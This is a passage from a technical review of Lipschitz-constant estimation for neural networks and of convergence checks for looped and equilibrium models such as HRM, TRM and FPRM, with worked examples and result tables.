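for all values of Δx and b, where Δf is the change in the network's output. Because the sum is never negative for the real network, ‖Δf‖² is at most ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. Finding the best weights is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem that requires a certain matrix to have no eigenvalues of the wrong sign. Standard software can solve it.

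In the two-layer example, the weights 1/4 and 4 satisfy the inequality with ρ = 1, because the right-hand side minus the left-hand side is (Δx₁ − b₁/2)² + (Δx₂ − 2b₂)², which can't be negative. LipSDP therefore gives the exact constant, 1, while the product gives 4. A variant that uses the same weight for every neuron in a layer takes less computation, but its best bound here is 2.125.

LipSDP is not always exact. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x, so its constant is 1, but LipSDP gives 2 because the inequalities above don't include the fact that the two neurons are never active together. The norm of the product of this network's weight matrices is also 2, so for ReLU networks that norm is not always a lower bound on the true constant. Fazlyab and colleagues assumed that it was. Because their bounds were close to this norm for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten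 digits, they concluded that the bounds nearly match those networks' true constants.

The main drawback of LipSDP is its running time. With a separate weight for each neuron, the program took 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues handled 50,000 neurons in 500 layers by cutting the network into short pieces and multiplying the bounds for the pieces, which makes the overall bound somewhat looser. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) replaced the one large matrix condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones, which saves time without loosening the bound. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than the product bound.

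### The variant of LipSDP that was wrong

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a third variant, LipSDP-Network, which adds inequalities for pairs of neurons, and presented it as the most accurate. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that these inequalities can be false.

The lemma behind them treats the gap between two neurons like a single neuron. According to the lemma, if the gap between their inputs changes by a, the gap between their outputs changes by some b between 0 and a. Pauli and colleagues gave a counterexample with ReLU, in which the input to one neuron rises from −1.5 to 0 and the input to the other rises from 0 to 1. The first input rises by 0.5 more than the second, so a = 0.5. But the first output stays at 0 while the second rises by 1, so the gap between the outputs changes in the opposite direction, with b =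 −1.

The error can make the bound meaningless. Pauli and colleagues built a two-neuron network that approximates a cosine curve and has a maximum slope of about 0.93. LipSDP-Network accepts any positive number, however small, as a Lipschitz bound for this network. Using 0.001 in the margin formula would give a radius more than 900 times too large.

The variants with one weight per neuron or per layer don't use the false lemma, so their bounds remain valid. But Luo and colleagues still cite the lemma when they describe the method in their 2026 review. Before relying on a LipSDP bound, a reader should check that the matrix of weights, usually called T, is diagonal.

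### Reported bounds for ResNet18

*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, June 2025) compared three methods on ResNet18 with ImageNet photographs. GloRo uses the product of spectral norms. LipDiff rewrites LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem that ordinary deep learning software can handle. The paper's own method, RS-LMI, checks each layer in a small random set of directions.

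| Method | Test accuracy | Reported bound | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 35.5% | 195,633 | 5.3 GB |
| LipDiff | 66% | 52,546 | 116.8 GB |
| RS-LMI | 63% | 65,464 | 5.4 GB |

Each method was tested on a separately trained network, so the table doesn't show which gives the tightest bound for the same weights. The two lower figures are also less certain than the word "bound" suggests. LipDiff used approximate eigenvalues because the exact version could not handle a network of this size. RS-LMI could miss the direction in which a layer stretches its input most, and ul Abdeen and colleagues claim only that its result holds "with high probability".

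They also state a theorem that the LipSDP bound equals the product of the layers' spectral norms, which would make a layer-by-layer check as tight as the full program. The two-layer example contradicts this, since LipSDP gives 1 and the product gives 4. The product is still a valid upper bound, but splitting the problem into layers loses the tighter bound that LipSDP provides.

Even if all three figures are correct, they are too large to be very useful. With a bound of 52,546, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of about 0.0001. For a much smaller CIFAR-10 network with 80% accuracy, LipDiff reported a bound of 14.8, which certifies a radius of about 0.05 for a margin of 1.

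### Bounds over a region

A certificate for one image needs a Lipschitz bound only near that image. A local method starts with a region, such as all images whose pixels differ from the original by at most 0.1, and works out the range of values that each neuron's input can take there. A neuron whose range is entirely positive is always active in that region, and one whose range is entirely negative is always inactive, so only the remaining neurons add uncertainty to the bound.

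In the two-layer example, consider the region around (−3, −2) where each coordinate can vary by up to 1. The input to the first neuron stays between −8 and −4, and the input to the second between −1.5 and −0.5. These ranges prove that neither neuron is active anywhere in the region, so the output is constant there and the local Lipschitz constant is 0. A gradient sampled at (−3, −2) is also 0, but it gives the slope only at that point, so it can't prove that the output is constant across the region.

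Jordan and Dimakis computed exact local constants. Their method, LipMIP, represents each undecided neuron by a variable that must be 0 or 1, and gives the problem to a solver that searches the combinations. Stopping the search early still gives a valid upper bound. LipMIP took about 70 seconds on average for networks with 60 hidden neurons, and its worst-case running time grows exponentially, so Jordan and Dimakis did not expect it to work on large image classifiers.

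A local bound covers only the region it was computed for, so certifying 10,000 images means repeating the calculation for each one, and the results give no bound for images that arrive later.

### Sampling and adversarial search

Any two inputs give a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which can't be smaller than the change in output divided by the change in input. One pair with a ratio of 12 is therefore enough to refute a claimed constant of 10, but a million pairs with ratios below 10 don't prove it. Successful adversarial attacks also give lower bounds, as the ResNet-56 example showed, but failed ones don't.

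The steepest points of a ReLU network are hard to find because the slope is constant within each region and jumps at the boundaries, so a search can't tell which direction leads to a steeper region. On the ten-layer network where the grid search found a slope of 17.1, Scaman and Virmaux also tried simulated annealing, a standard random search method, and it found only 5.8. The grid search was feasible because that network had only two input coordinates. It is impossible for photographs, which have thousands.

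Gradients from standard software can also make a true claim look false, though rarely. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x everywhere and so has a Lipschitz constant of 1. PyTorch takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, so it reports a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis proved that almost no ReLU networks have this problem. Comparing the outputs at two separate inputs avoids it.

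*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, a robustness score that extrapolates from sampled gradients. For each image, the method takes 500 batches of 1,024 random nearby points and records the steepest gradient in each batch. It then fits a probability distribution with a finite upper limit to these 500 maxima and uses the fitted limit as an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. Dividing the margin by this estimate gives the score, which estimates the distance within which no attack can succeed.

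Their own experiments show that the score is not a guarantee. A valid certificate can never exceed the distance of a known attack, but for the image classifier Inception-v3, the score exceeded the distance of an attack they had already found on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the label the attack aimed for. For two other classifiers, this happened on at most 4% of images. They point out that the excess was usually small.

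Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the error can be much larger. Suppose a network first rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels. The rounding function is a staircase, so its gradient is zero at almost every random sample, and the CLEVER score indicates a very robust network. Yet the network is about as easy to fool as it was without the rounding. A staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is meant only for functions that have one, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps take up a fraction δ of each step, their slope is 1/δ. Steeper ramps raise the true constant, but they are also narrower, so a random sample is less likely to land on one.

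Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is for designers who know how their network works. Such a designer can ignore the staircase when computing gradients, since rounding barely changes the image. They tested this on an ImageNet classifier by rounding each colour channel to 3 bits. For attacks aimed at the second most likely label, the average score was 0.10 with the rounding and 0.14 without it, so the rounding no longer made the network look more robust.

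The reply works when the designer knows what is hiding the gradients, but Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in that case. He objected that a user who doesn't know gets no warning. The reply also doesn't answer his more basic point that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". CLEVER can help to compare networks or find weak ones, but it still estimates the Lipschitz constant only from sampled points.

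### Comparison with exact values

Because LipMIP gives exact answers on small networks, Jordan and Dimakis could use it to measure the error of the other methods. They tested the methods in small regions around images, using classifiers that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and over a much larger region, using networks trained on artificial data.

| Method | What it proves | Error on digits | Error on artificial data |
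|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Lower bound | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | Nothing | −37% | +28% |
| FastLip (a local method) | Upper bound | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | +114% | +39% |
| Product of norms | Upper bound | +213% | +997% |

CLEVER was too low on one task and too high on the other, so a user can't correct for its error. On the digits, using its estimate would make a certified radius about 1.6 times too large. FastLip did better than LipSDP in the small regions, probably because most neurons there were always active or always inactive. It did much worse in the large region. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LipSDP and the product because they limit Euclidean distances, while Jordan and Dimakis measured distance by the largest change to any coordinate. Converting between the two measures loosens both bounds.

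On artificial data, training with a penalty on the squared weights produced a network with a larger exact Lipschitz constant than training with no penalty, contrary to the common assumption that such a penalty lowers the constant.

### Attention

None of these methods can give a finite global bound for a transformer with ordinary dot-product attention, which has no Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Newhouse and colleagues credit this result to Kim and colleagues (2021). Attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on dot products between tokens. If the other tokens are large, a small change to one token shifts the weights a lot, which moves the average between values that are far apart.

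Three tokens are enough to show this. Let each be a single number, with values 0, a and −a, and let all the learned weights be 1. If the first token changes from 0 to a small number t, its products with the three tokens become t², ta and −ta. Attention turns these into weights through the softmax function, which exponentiates them and scales the results to add up to 1. At t = 0 the weights are equal, and the output for the first token changes at the rate

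(1 + 2a²)/3.

The rate is 1 when a = 1, about 67 when a = 10, and about 6,667 when a = 100. Since a can be any number, no finite constant bounds the rate for all inputs.

If all three tokens stay between −B and B, however, the same calculation shows that the output for the first token never changes faster than 1 + 3B² as that token moves. Local bounds for real attention layers are also finite but depend on the size of the tokens, so an engineer who uses one must also check how large the tokens can get. For the first layer, the engineer can look up the largest entry in the table that turns words into numbers. For later layers, the engineer has to prove a limit on what the earlier layers can produce, or change the architecture to impose one, because other text could produce larger values than those observed on a batch of text.

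## Checking whether a repeated computation settles

A network can compute for longer without having more weights if it applies the same block repeatedly. Write z for the network's internal state, x for its input and f for the block. Each pass then computes

z_{i+1} = f(z_i, x).

A looped transformer applies the same transformer block repeatedly. The designer sets the number of passes, or the network computes it. A deep equilibrium model, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, outputs the fixed point of a repeated computation f on an input x, which is the state z* for which f(z*, x) = z*.

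Banach's theorem covers such a loop if f is a contraction in z, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that it is. Most transformers rescale each token to a standard size before attention, which keeps the Lipschitz constant finite but not necessarily below 1. An ordinary loop may therefore settle, cycle or grow without limit, and its behavior may vary with the input. Some equilibrium models have a structure that guarantees convergence, but most loops need to be checked for it.

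### The gradient shortcut

Developers want a fixed point partly because it makes training cheaper. To adjust the weights θ, they need to know how the final state depends on them. The usual method, backpropagation, works backwards through every pass and has to store the state from each one. At a fixed point, differentiating z* = f(z*, x) with respect to θ gives the answer from the last state alone:

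dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ.

Here I is the identity matrix and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f with respect to the state, evaluated at z*. The formula comes from the implicit function theorem. It requires that z* is a fixed point, that f is continuously differentiable and that I − J has an inverse.

Inverting the matrix I − J takes a lot of computation when it is large. If the spectral radius of J is below 1, the inverse equals the infinite sum I + J + J² + …, and the *one-step gradient* keeps only the first term, I. *On Training Implicit Models* (2021) studies such shortcuts and includes a convergence proof that assumes the stronger condition that the norm of J is below 1.

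The one-step gradient can be far from the true gradient even at an exact fixed point. Suppose the state is a single number and f(z) = az + θ. The fixed point is θ/(1 − a), so its derivative with respect to θ is 1/(1 − a). This is 2 for a = 0.5 and 100 for a = 0.99, but the one-step gradient is 1 in both cases.

*Solve the Loop* (2026) derives the exact formula by explicitly assuming that f is a contraction on some ball of states. Banach's theorem then gives the fixed point, and the implicit function theorem gives the gradient, so only the assumption needs to be checked.

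### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the one-step gradient to train a small network, HRM, on hard Sudokus, mazes and the abstract visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. HRM has 27 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 examples. Its low-level module updates its state at every step, and its high-level module updates after the low-level one has taken several steps.

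The paper applies the implicit function theorem to an "idealized" HRM, whose low-level module runs until it converges. For the real model, it plots the residuals, which measure how much the state changes from one step to the next and which generally fall. But Wang and colleagues designed HRM to avoid settling early, because further steps accomplish nothing once a network has settled. Each high-level update changes the problem the low-level module is solving, which restarts its convergence. This makes it harder to meet the condition the gradient depends on.

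In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) compared the justification with the settings used in the experiments. A forward pass ran the modules six times, in the order low, low, high, low, low, high, and training used only the gradients of the last two runs. The low-level module had therefore taken only one step since the high-level state last changed when the theorem was applied. The plot came from a different setting, with seven cycles of seven low-level steps. Even there, the high-level residual stayed well above zero throughout, and the low-level residual came closer to zero only after many cycles. Jolicoeur-Martineau granted that falling residuals give the argument some basis, but concluded that the model had probably not reached a fixed point where the theorem was applied.

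Jolicoeur-Martineau then built a smaller network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), that doesn't need the assumption. It uses one two-layer network in place of HRM's two modules. Each recursion updates a working state six times and the proposed answer once. Training runs two recursions without gradients to improve the starting state, then runs a third and backpropagates through all seven of its updates.

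| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 million | 87.4% | – | – | – |

TRM differs from HRM in several ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. Jolicoeur-Martineau tested this separately by putting the one-step gradient back into the 5-million-parameter TRM and changing nothing else, and its Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 56.5%. The experiment doesn't show whether the shortcut failed because the state was not at a fixed point or because J was too large to ignore, but in either case the theorem did not justify using the shortcut.

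HRM still solved more than half of the Sudokus, so its training must work for some other reason. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) suggest in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that it works like the training of diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn a noisy picture into a clean one without backpropagating through the whole sequence of steps. HRM similarly learns to go from any intermediate state directly to the answer, which doesn't require a fixed point. Ge and colleagues also found that a version without the high-level module did about as well and trained in less than half the time.

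Wang and colleagues also reported that HRM beat much larger language models on ARC-AGI, but it no longer does. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 75.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, well ahead of every small recursive model.

### Testing the fixed point directly

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested whether HRM stays at a solution once it has found one, as the outer loop repeats the model's whole forward pass. On the benchmark's hard Sudokus, later passes left a correct answer unchanged. But on very easy puzzles, with only one row or even one cell missing, the same model remained stable on only about 75%. On some it found the answer and then changed it to a wrong one, and on a few it never filled in the one missing cell correctly.

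HRM had been trained only on hard puzzles, so it had little training in leaving a nearly finished grid unchanged. Ren and Liu added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in. The failures on easy puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on the hard ones rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. The model could therefore learn the fixed-point property from suitable data, but a test on the original benchmark would not have revealed that the property was missing.

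Ren and Liu also found fixed points with wrong answers. In one example, the model had two attracting states, one correct and one wrong, and moved towards whichever was closer to its starting state. It solved the puzzle in one or two passes when it started near the correct state, but could remain stuck forever when it started closer to the wrong one. Such a loop can't be a contraction, because a contraction has only one fixed point. Its residual would also fall to zero at the wrong answer, so a small residual doesn't show that the answer is correct.

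The error averaged over the whole test set fell smoothly with each pass, which hid how it changed on individual puzzles. On a typical puzzle, the error either stayed level for many passes and then dropped to zero at once, or never dropped.

Because a different start can avoid a false fixed point, Ren and Liu ran the model on nine versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, then took a majority vote among the runs that halted. This alone raised accuracy to 73.2%. Combining it with the easier training puzzles and a vote among ten saved versions of the network raised accuracy to 96.9%.

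In *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026) say their Contraction Mapping Model "explicitly" enforces convergence to a stable state. They train it with extra loss terms derived from the conditions for a stable equilibrium. Such a penalty doesn't guarantee convergence. The model solves 93.7% of the hard Sudokus with 5 million parameters, but that accuracy doesn't show that its computation is a contraction.

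### A residual test at run time

*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes FPRM, a looped transformer that runs until its state barely changes, so it can make more passes on harder puzzles.

Each pass starts from the previous output multiplied by a number α₂, plus a multiple of the input. Let λ_f be the Lipschitz constant of the stack of layers that follows. The Lipschitz constant of a whole pass is then at most α₂λ_f, and their theorem states that the loop converges to a unique fixed point if

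α₂λ_f < 1.

α₂ can be read from the trained weights, but λ_f is the constant of several transformer layers and is hard to bound. If α₂ were 0.1, applying the theorem would require proving that λ_f is below 10. A tiny α₂ would make the condition easier to meet, but Movahedi and colleagues point out that too strong a contraction limits what the network can express. They start α₂ at a small value and let training change it, so nothing enforces the condition. They acknowledge that in practice the contraction factor is "not guaranteed".

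For some inputs, FPRM did not converge. Its state kept moving around within a small region. Movahedi and colleagues explain this by the eigenvalues of J at the fixed point. If one of them is −1.2, a small displacement changes sides on every pass and grows by 20% each time. Their remedy is damping, which moves the state only a fraction η of the way to its next value:

new state = η f(z, x) + (1 − η) z.

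Damping does not move the fixed points, but it changes each eigenvalue λ to 1 − η(1 − λ). With η = 0.5, the −1.2 becomes −0.1, and the displacement shrinks quickly. But an eigenvalue of +1.2 becomes 1 + 0.2η, which is above 1 for every positive η. The damping theorem therefore requires every eigenvalue to have a real part below 1, and it guarantees convergence only from states close enough to the fixed point.

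The program divides the largest change in any coordinate by the largest coordinate of the new state, and stops when this relative residual falls below a threshold. If the residual does not improve for several passes, the program reduces η. The program can also stop because η has become very small, so a log should record which rule ended the run. The residual must come from the undamped step f(z, x) − z, as it does here, because a heavily damped state barely moves even when it is far from any fixed point.

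Movahedi and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 in their comparisons of computing cost, which is loose as evidence of convergence. By Conrad's stopping rule, a loop that contracts with q = 0.9 could still have an error nine times its last step, which at this threshold is about 90% of the size of the state. The test does work well for deciding when to stop. FPRM, which has 7 million parameters, scored 94.2% on the hard Sudokus, 87.0% on the mazes and 47.5% on ARC-AGI-1. It beat the TRM of the same size on all three, but scored lower on ARC-AGI-2, with 6.2%.

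### A guarantee for the linear part

Looped language models can also fail during training, when the state grows from pass to pass until the run breaks down. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced this to one part of the loop. They write each pass as

h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e),

where h is the state, e is the encoded input and R contains the attention and other nonlinear operations. If R is left out, the loop is linear, and it settles whenever the spectral radius of A is below 1. Parcae uses a diagonal A and computes its entries by a formula that always gives numbers between 0 and 1, so this condition is enforced by design.

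With the constraint, Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, while an ordinary looped model did so only at the lowest. The unconstrained model's spectral radius stayed below 1 in the runs that converged and was 1 or more in those that diverged. Prairie and colleagues trained Parcae models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

The condition covers only A, but the full loop also includes R, so the condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for a stable fixed point of the full loop. In one dimension, the slopes of A and R add. If A is 0.5 and R has slope 0.8 at the fixed point, the total is 1.3 and the fixed point is unstable, although A satisfies the condition. If A is 1.2 and R has slope −0.5, the total is 0.7 and the fixed point is stable, although A violates the condition.

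*Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) shows that, in a small variant of Parcae, constraining a diagonal A to entries below 1 keeps the state bounded, because normalization limits the size of R's output. A fixed point must therefore exist, but the loop may still circle forever without reaching it.

### Growth before decay

Buehlmaier then tested whether such loops settle, using ten sets of random weights and five values of the *carry* (the fraction of the old state that each pass keeps, which corresponds to A). For each loop that settled, Buehlmaier confirmed that the relative residual was below one part in a billion and computed the Jacobian J of the full pass.

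When every coordinate had the same carry, J had a spectral norm above 1 and a spectral radius below 1 at every verified fixed point. At a carry of 0.3, the norm averaged 1.88 and the radius 0.84. So none of these loops is a contraction in ordinary Euclidean distance, but each fixed point still attracts nearby states.

A disturbance can grow before it dies out, as with the earlier matrix of norm 10 and radius 0.5. The growth lasts much longer for the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9), which has radius 0.9 and norm above 5. Suppose a disturbance starts as (0, 1).

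| Passes | Length of the disturbance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 19.4 |
| 50 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.015 |

The disturbance grows for nine passes and doesn't fall below its original length until the 55th. If the loop were exactly linear, this would only delay its return to the fixed point. In a neural network, J describes the loop only near the fixed point, and a disturbance that grows nineteenfold may leave that region and never return. A spectral radius below 1 therefore establishes *local stability*, meaning that the loop returns to the fixed point from every state close enough to it, but it doesn't establish how close the state must be.

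Whether a map is a contraction also depends on how we measure length. If the second coordinate counts a hundred times as much as the first, the same matrix has a norm of about 0.93, and Banach's theorem applies. So a norm above 1 under the usual measure rules out contraction only under that measure. Buehlmaier suggests that a proof for these loops would need a measure of length adapted to the particular network, but does not provide one.

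The matrix also shows a danger in the one-step gradient. If the loop is z → Jz + θ with this J, increasing the second coordinate of θ by 1 moves the fixed point by (500, 10). The one-step formula gives a shift of (0, 1), almost at right angles to the true direction.

The finding that every radius was below 1 is limited evidence of stability, because Buehlmaier found the fixed points by running the loop, which almost never ends at an unstable one. The loops that did not settle are more informative. For one or two of the ten sets of weights, depending on the carry, the loop was still moving after 20,000 passes. Those loops might have settled later, and the test varied the weights rather than the starting state of one network. In a larger test with a carry of 0.9, the share that did not settle was 17–20% for narrower networks and 29% for the widest, which had 256 coordinates per token.

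### Settling on the wrong answer

A loop can have a stable fixed point that is useless. Buehlmaier trained a small model to copy a symbol across a gap of six positions. Each position had access only to itself and the one before, so the symbol had to travel one position per pass. Training always used eight passes.

| Passes at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Below 7 | Chance (about 7%) |
| 8 | 100% |
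| 9 | 89% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 12 or more | Chance |

The model could read out the right answer only briefly, before the loop settled, even though training had made the fixed point more stable, lowering its spectral radius from about 0.84 to 0.72. A proof that this loop converges would therefore have guaranteed only that the model ends in a state where its accuracy is at chance. Varying the number of passes between 7 and 16 during training kept the answer readable across that range, but accuracy fell outside it. These models had at most 32 coordinates per token, so larger ones may behave differently.

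*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) describes a more basic problem that makes convergence useless, in which the loop converges to the same output for every input. This happens when the loop is a contraction and receives the input only as its starting state, because a contraction converges to a single fixed point from any start. For example, the loop z → 0.5z + 1 always converges to 2. For the output to depend on the input, the loop must receive the input again on every pass, which Labovich calls *recall*. The loop z → 0.5z + x, where x is the input, is just as strong a contraction but converges to 2x.

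Without recall, a loop that isn't a contraction can have several fixed points, but Labovich proves that they are isolated for almost all weights of a smooth network. The input can then only determine which point from a fixed list the loop settles to. As the state settles, the effect of small changes to the input also vanishes exponentially, so training gets little signal about which point to reach. In experiments on running sums of bits, models without recall were trained on 32-bit sequences and never solved any of the harder test problems, which were 512 bits long.

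With recall, a stable fixed point can vary smoothly with the input. In Labovich's comparison of the best models of each kind, those that also normalized the state after each pass scored 13 points higher on hard Sudokus and 4.5 points higher on chess puzzles than those with recall alone. These stability conditions are also local, so they do not ensure that the loop reaches the fixed point from its actual starting state.

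### A procedure for checking

Anyone who can run the trained network can test a claim that it converges. The test should use the system's own number of passes, damping and numerical precision, since HRM's residual plot came from a longer run than its experiments used.

1. Measure the undamped residual for each input at the point where the system stops, and report the worst cases as well as the average. Include inputs that are easier, harder and longer than the training data.
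2. Run each input for much longer, perhaps ten times as many passes. Record the residual and the answer at every pass, because either can change without the other.
3. Start the same input from several different states, including some far from the usual one, and compare where they end.
4. At each settled state, estimate the spectral norm and spectral radius of J. Software can multiply J by a vector without storing the whole matrix, which makes this possible for large networks, though power iteration can underestimate the norm.

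| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Small residual at the stopping point | One more pass would change little | Whether a fixed point is near, or exists at all |
| Residual falls by a steady factor to the limit of numerical precision | This input settles from this start | Other inputs and starts |
| Residual levels off well above that limit | The loop has not settled in this run | Whether it would settle later |
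| Two starts settle at different states | The loop is not a contraction on any region containing both paths and their limits | Which state, if either, gives the right answer |
| All starts settle at the same state | Nothing tested contradicts a unique fixed point | Untested starts |
| Radius below 1 | The fixed point attracts nearby states | How near they must be |
| Norm below 1 | Small disturbances shrink on every pass | How small they must be |
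| Norm above 1 | The loop is not a contraction in Euclidean distance | Whether it still settles |
| Answer changes in the longer run | Accuracy depends on when the loop stops | Whether more varied training would fix it |

The function x + 1/x shows why the longer run matters. It has no fixed point, yet its residual keeps shrinking. The ratio of each residual to the previous one slowly approaches 1 instead of staying at some lower value.

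All these results are measurements at samples. Bounding the Lipschitz constant over a region would make a proof possible for a single input. Suppose that f has a constant of at most q, below 1, throughout a ball of radius R around the current state, and that the next pass moves the state by no more than (1 − q)R. Then f maps the ball into itself, and Banach's theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point inside. With q = 0.9 and R = 0.1, the second condition holds if the next pass moves the state by no more than 0.01. Meeting both conditions would prove the local assumption in *Solve the Loop* for that input. The method would fail for Buehlmaier's loops with a single carry value because their norms exceed 1 at the fixed point, unless someone found a better measure of length.

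Without such a bound, the system can still compute the residual for every input and withhold its answer if the residual stays high. HRM's false fixed points would pass that test, so the answer itself must also be checked. For Sudoku, a few lines of code can confirm that no digit repeats in a row, column or box and that the original clues are unchanged.

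## Building networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound

Engineers can choose a network's Lipschitz bound before training instead of measuring it afterward. They usually make every layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The product bound for the whole network is then 1, and the certified radius for an input is its margin divided by √2. Computing that radius takes a single run of the network.

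In principle, requiring a classifier to be 1-Lipschitz does not limit which classifications it can make. Newhouse and colleagues point out that dividing the scores of a classifier with Lipschitz constant L by L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing which score is highest. But the margins shrink by the same factor, so the certified radii are no larger than before. It is hard to train a network that satisfies the bound and also has large margins.

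Brau and colleagues group the methods by whether each imposes the Lipschitz constraint through the training objective, the formula that produces the weights, or the optimizer.

### Penalties

A matrix can stretch vectors by different factors in different directions. The factors along its main perpendicular directions are its singular values, and the largest is the spectral norm. If all the singular values of a square matrix equal 1, the matrix is orthogonal and leaves every length unchanged.

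Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training objective. It is zero only when W is orthogonal. One gradient step on this penalty turns a singular value s into

s + c · s(1 − s²),

where c depends on the weight of the penalty and the learning rate. With c = 0.001, a singular value of 1.1 falls only to 1.0998, and the next step on the main objective may push it up again. The penalty then only encourages the bound. With c = 1/2, the same singular value falls to 0.98, and any value between 0 and 2 ends up no larger than 1 in size. A full step of this kind therefore enforces the bound, provided that the matrix's norm was at most 2 beforehand and nothing changes the weights afterwards.

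Lip-Loop, a method from ul Abdeen and colleagues, trains two linked descriptions of one network, the first to fit the data and the second to satisfy a condition like LipSDP's, and stops when they agree to within a tolerance. The proof covers the second description, so the bound is again only approximate if the first is deployed. Lowering the bound didn't reduce accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits, which are an easy task. Lip-Loop reached 97.1% accuracy with a reported bound of 9.8, while ordinary training reached 96.5% with a bound of 140.6.

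### Spectral normalization

Miyato and colleagues (2018) proposed dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm, which gives a matrix of norm 1 if the computed norm is exact. But the norm is usually estimated by power iteration, and if the estimate is too small, the divided matrix has a norm above 1.

The matrix diag(1, 0.9) has a norm of 1, but two rounds of power iteration starting from the vector (0.1, 1) give an estimate of 0.902. Dividing the matrix by that estimate raises its norm to 1.108. Newhouse and colleagues also used two rounds, and the norms of their weights exceeded the target by about 10%. If ten layers each have a norm of 1.1, the product of the norms is 2.6, so certificates that assume a bound of 1 are 2.6 times too large.

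The remedy is to compute each norm accurately after training and use those values in the bound. The calculation in Newhouse and colleagues' paper takes the weights' norms as input, so its bound is valid with accurate norms but not with the target values.

### Orthogonal layers

Spectral normalization controls only the largest singular value of each weight matrix. The others may be far smaller, so the product of the norms can still be a loose bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because all their singular values are 1, so their product also has a norm of exactly 1.

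A parameterization produces orthogonal matrices from numbers that training can set freely. If θ is any square matrix and A = θ − θᵀ, then the matrix exponential exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + … is orthogonal. In two dimensions, A has rows (0, −t) and (t, 0), and exp(A) is a rotation by t radians. The Cayley transform (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ is also orthogonal, and it requires a matrix inverse instead of an infinite series. In both cases an ordinary optimizer can adjust θ, and the bound holds for every value of θ.

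The guarantee no longer holds if a program cuts the series short. If it stops at A²/2 and t is 1, the resulting matrix stretches vectors by a factor of 1.12. SOC is a layer that applies the exponential to convolutions, which are operations that use the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. It truncates the series, so its bound is approximate.

Optimizers can also preserve orthogonality directly. They start with an orthogonal weight matrix and multiply it by a small rotation at every update. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the weights stay orthogonal throughout training.

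### Activations and combined layers

ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it makes it hard for a network to reach the full slope that its Lipschitz bound allows. For example, the natural way to build |x| from ReLU is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which needs two weight matrices of norm √2. Scaling both to norm 1 gives |x|/2, which has half the allowed slope, and a classifier built this way would have smaller margins than necessary. Designers therefore prefer activations whose slope is 1 or −1 almost everywhere, such as the absolute value. MinMax, which outputs the larger and then the smaller of each pair of coordinates, also preserves the length of small changes to its input.

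Some layers include the activation in the guarantee. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer, or SLL, computes

x − 2 W D⁻¹ ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of WᵀW. In one dimension with W = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2 ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. In general, the layer's Jacobian is I − 2WD⁻¹SWᵀ, where S has a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The row sums make D large enough to keep the eigenvalues of WD⁻¹SWᵀ between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian then lie between −1 and 1, and because it is symmetric, its norm is at most 1.

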